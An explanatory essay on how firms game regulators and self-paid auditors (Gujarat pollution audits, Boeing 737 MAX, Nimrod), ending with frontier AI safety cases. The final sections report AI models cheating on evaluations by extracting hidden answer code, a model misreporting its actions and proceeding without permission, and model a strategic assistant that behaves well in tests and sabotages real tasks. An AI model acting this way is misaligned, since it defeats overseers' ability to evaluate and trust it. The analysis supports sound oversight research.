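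Gaming misleads car buyers, but it can save them money. Suppose real fuel-saving technology adds 1,000 to the cost of a car and saves its owner 600 in fuel, while gaming the test costs 100 and saves no fuel. If the carmaker passes all its savings on to buyers, gaming makes the car 900 cheaper, and the owner is 300 better off despite losing the 600 in fuel savings. If competition is weak and the carmaker passes on only half of its savings, the car is 450 cheaper and the owner is 150 worse off.

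Reynaert and Sallee simulated the car market under a wide range of assumptions and found that even buyers misled by the ratings gained on balance, because lower prices substantially outweighed the harm from false information. These simulated gains leave out the climate damage, which falls mostly on people who didn't buy the car. A regulator shouldn't count on customers to report this kind of gaming, because many of them would be worse off if it stopped.

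### Violations that change after a sanction

A firm that has been caught may continue its misconduct in a form that the regulator doesn't yet recognise. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) model this as an inspection game in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The regulator commits to a level of monitoring. If it catches and sanctions a firm, the firm can pay to redesign the violation, and the regulator then has to detect the new version from scratch.

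The paper finds three possible equilibria. The firm may comply from the start, stop violating the rules when the regulator first recognises the violation, or keep redesigning the violation. The second and third are possible because sanctions are limited. A large enough penalty would deter the firm even if the regulator rarely caught it, as in Becker's argument for high fines.

A simplified version with invented numbers can produce all three. Suppose 100 firms can each gain 10 a month from a harmful practice. When the regulator recognises a firm's practice, it imposes a sanction of 20. A redesign costs the firm 30 and lets it carry on at once. Ignoring the value of delay, another version is worth creating if

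10 × (months until recognition) > 20 + 30.

| Monthly chance of recognition | Average life of a version | What each firm does | Harm | Regulator's cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 months | Keeps redesigning | Never stops | 5 a month |
| 10% | 10 months | Keeps redesigning | Never stops | 10 a month |
| 25% | 4 months | Stops when first caught | Lasts 4 months on average | 100 in total |
| 60% | less than 2 months | Complies from the start | None | None |

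When the regulator doubles its monitoring from 5% to 10%, its caseload doubles but all 100 firms still cause harm every month. An agency that judged its work by the number of cases would report this as a success. No firm stops redesigning until monitoring exceeds 20%.

The threshold is sharp in this example because all the firms are alike. If some gained less from the practice or found redesign more expensive, they would stop at lower levels of monitoring, and harm would fall more gradually. Higher sanctions would also lower the threshold for stopping redesign, for instance to 12.5% at a sanction of 50.

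Jin and colleagues are interested in regulators that use AI to monitor firms. AI could raise a regulator's recognition rate above the threshold, but firms can use AI too. If AI cut the cost of a redesign from 30 to 10 in the example, the threshold would rise to 33%, and a recognition rate of 25% would no longer be enough.

Human review can also become a bottleneck. Suppose a monitoring tool has a 25% chance of flagging each violation in a given month, so it flags 25 of the 100 firms, and officials can review 24 flags a month. If every flag is correct, officials recognise nearly all of the flagged violations, and firms stop once caught. If the tool also flags 35 innocent practices a month, officials can review only 40% of the flags. The chance that they recognise a given violation falls to 10% a month, and firms keep redesigning their practices. Reducing false alarms could then deter firms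 more than detecting more violations would.

*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* applies the same idea to competition law, where firms can use algorithms to change how a harmful practice looks while keeping prices high. The article distinguishes detecting conduct from recognising it as harmful, and argues that enforcement depends on how quickly agencies learn new patterns. Enforcement also depends on how the rule is worded, because a ban on one specific method leaves open whether each redesign is legal. US vehicle rules generally ban any undisclosed device that weakens emission controls in normal driving, so Volkswagen's cheating remained illegal after a 2014 update made it harder to find.

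## Auditors and inspectors paid by the firm

A regulator that can't check every firm can require firms to hire a checker. Listed companies hire accountants to audit their books, and companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate those bonds. In aviation, the checker may be one of the firm's own engineers. The regulator then depends on someone whose income comes from the firm, and a firm that chooses its own checker can look for one who will overlook problems.

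### What a false report is worth to an auditor

Suppose a plant exceeds its pollution limit, and the auditor it hired has to decide whether to report this. If the auditor does, the plant will hire someone else next year. Let V be the profit the auditor expects from keeping the plant as a client, d the chance that the regulator discovers a false report, and L what the auditor loses if that happens, in fines and lost business. Honesty pays the auditor at least as well as a false report when

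V ≤ d × L.

The truth-telling condition applies here too, with the client's future business replacing the cost of repairs. Suppose an auditor has 15 clients, each worth 20 in future profit, and would lose its licence for a false report. Its loss if caught, L, is then 300, so honesty is more profitable if the chance of discovery, d, is at least about 7%. If the regulator barely checks the reports and discovers only 2% of the false ones, falsely passing a plant costs the auditor 6 on average but keeps a client worth 20.

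An honest auditor may also lose other clients. If three more plants leave because they hear it is strict, V rises to 80 and the required chance of discovery rises to 27%. An auditor that fakes its readings also saves the cost of taking them.

Credit ratings provide some evidence that V matters. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

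An auditor with 60 clients would lose 1,200 if it lost its licence, so a 1.7% chance of discovery would be enough to keep it honest about any one client. This suggests that a few large auditors would be more reliable than many small ones. Duflo and colleagues agree that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, but add that recent US history shows concentration isn't enough without oversight.

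### The experiment in Gujarat

The regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996, the state's High Court required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit because inspections seemed to be failing. Most of the plants in the study had to hire a private audit firm to visit three times a year and measure pollution.

An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw its certificate for an inaccurate report. Despite these seemingly strict rules, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings. Plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000.

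In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system at about half of 473 plants, choosing that half at random. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

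The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked some of these plants too, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The table compares the two groups at that point. The figures for all pollutants are approximate because they come from regression estimates.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the reformed scheme |
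|---|---|---|
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings of all pollutants within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |

The auditors had apparently made up readings that showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. Plants that clean up just enough to comply would also have many readings slightly below the limit, but the back-checks found no such cluster.

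The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and the average understatement of pollution levels by nearly 70%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and these firms reported compliance less often at plants in the reformed scheme than at the others. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed scheme, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the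 limit, but in under 10% of those against plants less than 50% over it. More accurate reports therefore gave other plants little reason to change.

The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on several very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had polluted heavily before. They estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

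The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. The accuracy bonus has the best separate evidence. When it began in the second year, reported pollution at plants in the scheme rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This comparison isn't random, so anything else that changed for those plants at the same time could also explain the rise. Back-checks also seem to have helped. Auditors who had recently experienced one became more accurate even at plants outside the scheme, perhaps because they realised that back-checks could happen there too. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation, because auditors who worked in both groups could spend the extra money on better work in either. There is no separate evidence on random assignment or central payment.

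### Checking the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but lets some of the manufacturer's employees check designs on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees are called authorized representatives. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people on board.

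The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down.

The fullest account of the certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

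Boeing withheld several important facts from the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew of the test, and House investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing also delivered aircraft knowing that most had a faulty alert, which was meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. An authorized representative also knew about the fault and did not tell the FAA.

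In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed to the plan. In 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to approve removing MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

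Boeing also overestimated how well pilots would cope with a malfunction in MCAS, a system that most of them didn't know existed. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the first crash, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use. The crew on the next flight had no such help and countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. Relying on a single sensor was another misjudgement, and neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as critical to safety.

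These mistakes are hard to fully separate from concealment. In 2015 a representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. In 2016 a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor data, but those concerns never reached the FAA. Boeing therefore had reason to question its assumptions, even if its managers believed them.

The FAA also chose not to pursue some issues. It accepted Boeing's argument that a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings would be impractical and too expensive, although every other Boeing airliner has one. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the agency asked too few questions about pilot training and technical design. Treating MCAS as critical to safety would have brought closer scrutiny. But the FAA didn't know about a redesign, so it couldn't decide whether to examine it, and its offices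 shared information poorly.

The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reached a similar view of the FAA's oversight. Limits in the agency's guidance and processes led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). But AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the inspector general found Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, which were evidently not enough to uncover the problem.

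For an authorized representative, V includes his job and his relations with colleagues. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The penalty for silence, L, was often small or zero because some omissions broke no rule. For example, Boeing had no duty to tell the FAA about the ten-second test. As with US banks' risk models, more checking can't make up for the lack of a penalty.

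### Why regulators delegate anyway

The strongest argument for delegation is expertise, and the 737 MAX partly supports it. Boeing's representatives noticed the weaknesses in MCAS years before the crashes, while FAA officials misunderstood the system. But Boeing then didn't act on the warnings, and the FAA didn't hear them. If the FAA had used its own staff instead, they might have been more independent but noticed fewer problems.

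Delegation also saves public money. If the Gujarat regulator visited all 20,000 of its plants three times a year, it would need 300 teams making 200 visits each. If private auditors made the visits and the regulator repeated a fifth of them, it would need only 60 teams. Public inspectors also aren't always more honest than private auditors, and Duflo and colleagues note that regulators in India face similar problems with their own staff.

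Employees who already know a design can check each part as soon as it is ready, while an outside official would first have to learn how the design works. The time saved matters to a manufacturer facing competition. Boeing was trying to catch up with a new Airbus model, and senior managers on the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. The same time pressure makes it harder for an employee to insist on another test.

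### Remedies, and how firms can respond

Several remedies each change one part of the auditor's condition. In the earlier example, suppose the plant would pay up to 50 to avoid a bad report, and a re-audit always exposes a false report. The table shows the smallest bribe, if any, that the auditor would need to pass the plant.

| Remedy | Future business at stake (V) | Chance of discovery (d) | Loss if discovered (L) | Bribe needed |
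|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2% | 300 | None |
| Rotation after one more year | 5 | 2% | 300 | 1 |
| Liability that doubles the loss | 20 | 2% | 600 | None |
| Regulator assigns the auditor | 0 | 2% | 300 | 6 |
| Re-audits of one report in five | 20 | 20% | 300 | 40 |
| Assignment and re-audits together | 0 | 20% | 300 | 60 |

Only the combination in the last row makes a false report cost the auditor more than the plant would pay for it. Duflo and colleagues similarly argue that without back-checks, plants could easily use bribes to undo the new payment system in their reforms, and that without random assignment, auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

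When the regulator assigns the auditor, the plant can't dismiss a strict one, but it can still offer a bribe or a job, or avoid the audit altogether. Each year, about 30% of the Gujarat plants in the reformed scheme filed no report. Plants that didn't file usually claimed that the rule didn't apply to them. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants in the comparison group stayed out of the system. In complex industries, a newly assigned auditor also needs time to learn the business, so the researchers suggest assignments of more than a year. Evaluators placed inside AI companies would need such time too, but a long stay gives a firm more opportunity to win them over.

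A flat fee that covers the cost of testing stops auditors from competing on price. But an auditor who skips the tests can keep the money saved or share it with the firm. The firm can also encourage auditors to skip tests by making a thorough audit slow and tedious, for instance by delaying access to equipment or handing over too many documents to review.

**Re-audits.** If a plant runs its pollution controls on the day of the audit and turns them off afterwards, an unannounced back-check will make an honest auditor look inaccurate. Plants in both Gujarat groups could have done this because they knew the audit dates in advance. A firm can also try to influence the second checker. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff reported that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times during recertification of the 737 MAX. Re-audits also have the same commitment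 problem as inspections.

Compulsory rotation limits how long an auditor can work for the same firm, so the auditor has less future business to lose by being strict. But the firm still chooses the next auditor, so a reputation for leniency helps auditors win work. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting. Firms can also avoid telling a new auditor about problems that the previous one knew about. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation for company auditors around the time of the 2002 accounting reforms, but it did not become law.

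**Liability.** Making auditors pay for the harm caused by false reports raises L, but only up to what they own. A firm can hire a small auditor with little to lose, or promise to cover the auditor's losses. Auditors may also protect themselves by writing reports too vague to prove false. Liability has little effect if nobody checks the reports. Gujarat's auditors risked losing their certificates, but the regulator distrusted their reports so much that its review was mostly a formality.

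Rotation and assignment are harder to apply to employees who check their own company's work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued that Boeing's silence about the ten-second test showed the need for a disclosure requirement. A legal duty to pass on such results would make silence punishable and help an employee resist a manager who wanted the result kept quiet. The company could respond by keeping its representatives away from meetings where engineers discuss problems, or by not running tests that might go badly. The FAA would therefore also need to specify some tests itself and require Boeing to submit every result.

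## Safety cases from frontier AI developers

Some of the engineers who checked the 737 MAX for the government worked for Boeing, which wanted to sell it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have a similar conflict of interest because they often choose the tests for their own models, run them and interpret the results. OpenAI has begun to present its conclusions as safety cases, a format it took from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

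### The parts of a safety case

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that is about to release an AI coding assistant and wants to show that the assistant won't write code with security vulnerabilities. The table sets out a simple safety case for the assistant.

| Part | In the coding assistant's safety case |
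|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant is very unlikely to sabotage customers' code |
| Argument | An assistant that sabotaged customers' code would also sabotage code in tests, and testers would notice |
| Evidence | The assistant wrote secure code in all 1,000 tests |
| Assumptions | It behaves the same way in tests and in use, and testers recognise every vulnerability |

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it pursues objectives its developer doesn't want, and that a misaligned assistant would sabotage 1% of tasks at random. A misaligned assistant's chance of passing 1,000 tests would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the assistant passes, the odds that it is misaligned fall from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

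Kovařík and colleagues call this a naïve safety case. A regulator could easily confirm that the company ran 1,000 tests, but it would be much harder to confirm that the assistant behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. If it behaves differently, the figure of 1 in 20,000 is meaningless.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early framework for AI, describes four kinds of safety argument. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful models, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that it has reason to trust. Each kind of argument needs different evidence. For example, to show that a model cannot do something, the developer has to try hard to make the model do it.

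A safety case also covers only a particular use. Even if the coding assistant was safe on an isolated computer, the company would need a new argument before connecting it to the internet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that existing work on safety cases for frontier AI needs new foundations, and draws on the experience of older industries.

### The Nimrod safety case

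A safety case completed in 2005 for the RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft missed the fire risk that destroyed one of them the following year. On 2 September 2006, the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe, most likely after an overflow during mid-air refuelling.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot pipe. The ministry's team later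 rated that hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

The Nimrod Review blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork, which was a careless but honest error. But the review also found that BAE Systems deliberately concealed from its customer how many hazards it had left unresolved.

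Penalties for false reports are better suited to concealment than to complacency, because only a manager who knows that a report is misleading can weigh the fine against the benefit. A manager who is sure that the aircraft is safe does not expect to be fined. At the Nimrod handover, a careful reader could have caught both the concealment and the complacency by asking what had happened to the open hazards.

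*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry (Haddon-Cave, 2017), listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases. Many of the cases were long and obscure, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Their writers were often consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. At the Nimrod's home base, few of the people who flew and maintained it knew it had a safety case. Auditors tended to check whether the writers had followed the right process, not whether their argument was sound. An inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases.

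Haddon-Cave also criticised the format of safety cases, because someone who sets out to prove that an aircraft is safe may look only for reasons why it is. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on how to control the risks. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to UK MAA (2014), a presentation by the military aviation regulator that the UK set up after the review. He still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them to think about risk.

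AI developers release new models every few months, and a series of releases without serious harm could make people complacent in the same way as a 30-year record, even though no single model has been in use that long.

### What the law requires and what developers promise

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. Aesop Academy (2026) summarises the law as requiring large frontier developers to publish a yearly framework explaining how they identify, reduce and manage catastrophic risks. A framework describes how a company will judge its models in general, but it doesn't argue that a particular model is safe, as a safety case would.

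The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a Safety and Security Model Report. OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or if connecting the model to new systems increases the risk. These reports resemble safety cases more than frameworks do, because each covers one model and the developer must keep it current. A report that uses the test results to argue that the risk is acceptable is closer to a safety case than one that only lists the results. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

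The table compares these documents with a New York law and with two companies' own commitments, as of December 2026.

| Document | Type | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Framework under California's SB 53 | Company-wide framework | Law, in effect since January 2026 |
| Framework under New York's RAISE Act | Company-wide framework | Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Model report under the EU code | Report on one model | Voluntary code, linked to a binding law |
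| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Company's own report on risk | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| OpenAI's safety cases for training | Argument about one training run | OpenAI's own guidelines |

The last two rows are promises, because a company can change its own policy, but promises can become legal duties. OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the requirements in California and Europe. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes it from the company's older Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond the law. TensorFeed describes the new document as the legally enforceable part. Any developer therefore has a reason to promise less in the document that regulators can enforce, much as a firm facing a price cap has a reason not to reveal how far it could cut its costs.

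OpenAI's proposal for training comes closest to a full safety case. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

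*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives the most detailed account of the guidelines. The safety case has to cover the model's alignment training, the sealed environment in which it runs and the monitoring of its actions. Someone outside the team that wrote the case then looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. This directly addresses Haddon-Cave's worry about authors who look only for reassurance. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and the company prepares a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem undermines the case.

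Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so they may face the same pressures as Boeing's representatives. But they are far more senior, and under the guidelines the leader responsible for a training run is held accountable in performance reviews for its safety case and any incident. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

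By 18 November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, which had previously been an aspiration. It also wrote that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. This is consistent with the September post, since a company can start writing safety cases before they are as rigorous as it would like. Outsiders can't judge from OpenAI's account how good the cases are.

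### Choices that affect the conclusion

Even an honest safety case depends on decisions the developer makes before it has a result to report. Events in 2026 illustrate how much these decisions can matter, but they are not evidence that anyone made the decisions to get a favourable answer.

The developer usually defines the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports preliminary evidence that an unreleased OpenAI model, Astra, "may meet" it. OpenAI also decided how much evidence was enough to act on, and it acted before it had proof. Another company with the same threshold could have waited for proof and run its model under weaker controls in the meantime.

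In mid-2026, some OpenAI staff began using a new model that could work on a task for a long time without help. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the staff saw failures that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured, and that the company paused access. A model that works for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted, so short tests can miss problems that appear in long tasks. OpenAI then built new tests from these failures and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use.

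Developers also decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities. If a model completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably conclude that it can't do the task, while a tester who tries ten times has a 65% chance of seeing it succeed. A developer that wants to show its model is incapable therefore gains by running the test fewer times, unlike the firm in the earlier example, which gained by repeating a test that its unsafe system passed one time in five.

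The software and instructions that testers give a model matter as well. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before publishing a report on it in June. OpenAI gave METR the final version, a version called "railfree", access to the model's raw reasoning, and instructions for outside testers on setting up its Codex software. METR believes the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Because METR ran these tests, they show what a thorough evaluator needs but not how much effort OpenAI puts into its own tests.

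METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts.

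| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tests can measure |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. A developer would prefer the highest figure when advertising the model and the lowest in a safety case arguing that the model was incapable of serious harm. The lowest figure may also understate some dangers, because finding a way into hidden files is a skill that a hacker could use.

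Test results apply only to the version that the developer tested, and later training can make a model worse. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a newsletter post by thezvi that quotes the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. The newer model was less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to continue without permission. OpenAI would have missed both problems if it had relied on the results for GPT-6 Astra. It hopes to train future models from the same base, and will need new test results for those too.

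A developer can also compare its model with other models rather than with a fixed limit. METR had no robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other scores OpenAI had shared. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This comparison is reasonable if people already use similar models without serious harm. But if each new model is 10% more capable than the last, the newest will be 77% more capable than the original after six releases, even though none was far ahead of its predecessor.

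**When to test.** Companies' safety policies typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The date of a finding can determine when protections begin. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI already monitored training and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. It extended this monitoring to all other tool use by its Astra model only after deciding on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

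A developer may control what outside testers can publish. METR's agreement with OpenAI required the company to review and approve METR's report. METR understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

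### When reporting a dangerous result costs more than the fine

Honest reporting can be expensive. OpenAI's stricter controls on research caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security, and the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. The truth-telling condition used earlier for a plant with costly repairs also shows when a fine is large enough to make a developer report honestly and accept such costs.

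Suppose a developer has a yearly turnover of $40 billion, and its tests show that a new model exceeds a danger threshold. If it reports the result, it has to delay the release while it builds safeguards, which costs it $1.5 billion in lost profit. If it hides the result and the regulator finds out, it pays a fine of at most $1.2 billion, because the law caps the fine at 3% of turnover, the same percentage as in the EU's AI Act for providers of general-purpose models.

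Suppose first that the regulator finds out before the release and imposes the full delay as well as the fine. Hiding the result then costs $2.7 billion if the regulator discovers it. With a detection probability of d, honesty pays when

1.5 ≤ d × (1.5 + 1.2), or d ≥ 0.56.

If the regulator discovers a hidden result only after the developer has earned the $1.5 billion, the developer keeps its gain and pays only the fine. The condition becomes 1.5 ≤ 1.2d, which no probability d can satisfy. Even if the regulator caught every developer that hid a result, each would still gain $0.3 billion after paying the fine.

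The table shows the detection probability needed for different costs of delay.

| Cost of delay | Discovery imposes the full delay | Developer keeps half of its gain | Developer keeps all of its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 29% | 34% | 42% |
| $1.5 billion | 56% | 77% | impossible |
| $3 billion | 71% | impossible | impossible |

A detection probability of 56% is high. The engineers in Gujarat repeated 20% of the auditors' readings and could sample a chimney without the plant's help. To repeat a developer's tests, a regulator would need access to the right version of the model and perhaps to its raw reasoning, as METR did. If the regulator detected only 20% of hidden results, the fine would have to be $6 billion, or 15% of turnover, even if discovery always imposed the full delay.

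Discovery could cost a developer more than the fine. If it also lost $2 billion through lawsuits and departing customers, the required probability would fall from 56% to 32%, or to 47% if it kept its gain. Managers may also report a bad result because they don't want to cause a disaster. However, $1.2 billion is the maximum fine, and a regulator may impose much less.

Acting quickly helps the regulator in this example because it reduces the gain that the developer keeps. Suppose the $1.5 billion builds up evenly over three months of early sales. If the regulator stops sales after one month, the developer keeps $0.5 billion and the required probability is 68%. After two months, the required probability is 88%. Deterrence becomes impossible once the developer's gain exceeds $1.2 billion, which happens after about ten weeks.

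### A model that recognises the test

In all these calculations, the developer is the party that might mislead the regulator. Kovařík and colleagues argue that the model itself may also respond strategically to a test. The model only has to behave as though it were choosing its actions to reach a goal, and it doesn't have to be conscious or want anything in the human sense.

In one example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 real tasks only if the testers find no sabotage. If a misaligned assistant can always tell tests from real tasks, it writes secure code in every test and sabotages the real tasks. The 1,000 clean results are then no evidence that the assistant is safe.

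Suppose instead that the company makes its tests so realistic that the assistant can't tell the difference. The assistant has to choose a single probability of sabotage, p, for every task. If it gains 1 from each real task it sabotages and nothing from honest work, it maximises

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p.

The first factor is the assistant's chance of passing all the tests, and the second is the expected number of real tasks it then sabotages. The assistant's best choice is p = 1/1,001. The company then catches it 63% of the time, and if it doesn't, the assistant sabotages about ten real tasks. If the company doubled the number of tests, the assistant would choose a smaller p, so the chance of catching it would stay at about 63%, but the sabotage would fall by half to about five tasks.

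The result is sensitive to how much the assistant gains from honest work. If writing secure code were worth even 1% as much to it as sabotage, it would do best to write secure code every time, because it would lose too much by failing the tests.

Small clues can undo much of the benefit of realistic tests. Suppose that 5% of real tasks contain a clue that could never appear in a test. The assistant can then behave perfectly until it sees such a clue, and no number of tests would reveal this strategy. In this example, waiting for a clue is the assistant's best strategy if clues appear in more than about one real task in a thousand. If the clues appear only in tests instead, the assistant may sabotage a task that has no clue because the task is probably real. Some tasks without clues are tests, so the testers have a chance to catch it.

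The table compares four assumptions about a misaligned assistant.

| Assumption | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Tasks sabotaged out of 10,000, if released |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotages 1% of tasks at random | 0.004% | 100 |
| Strategic, can't recognise tests | 37% | 10 |
| Strategic, sees a clue in 5% of real tasks | 100% | 500 |
| Strategic, always recognises tests | 100% | 10,000 |

The first row is the naïve safety case, which treats the assistant as a fixed source of risk. The second row shows that even perfect tests could badly mislead an honest company. An assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned at the start would still have a 27% chance after passing, compared with less than 1 in 20,000 in the naïve case. All four rows assume that testers notice every act of sabotage. An assistant would have less reason to hold back from sabotage if it could write vulnerabilities that testers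 miss or that look like ordinary mistakes.

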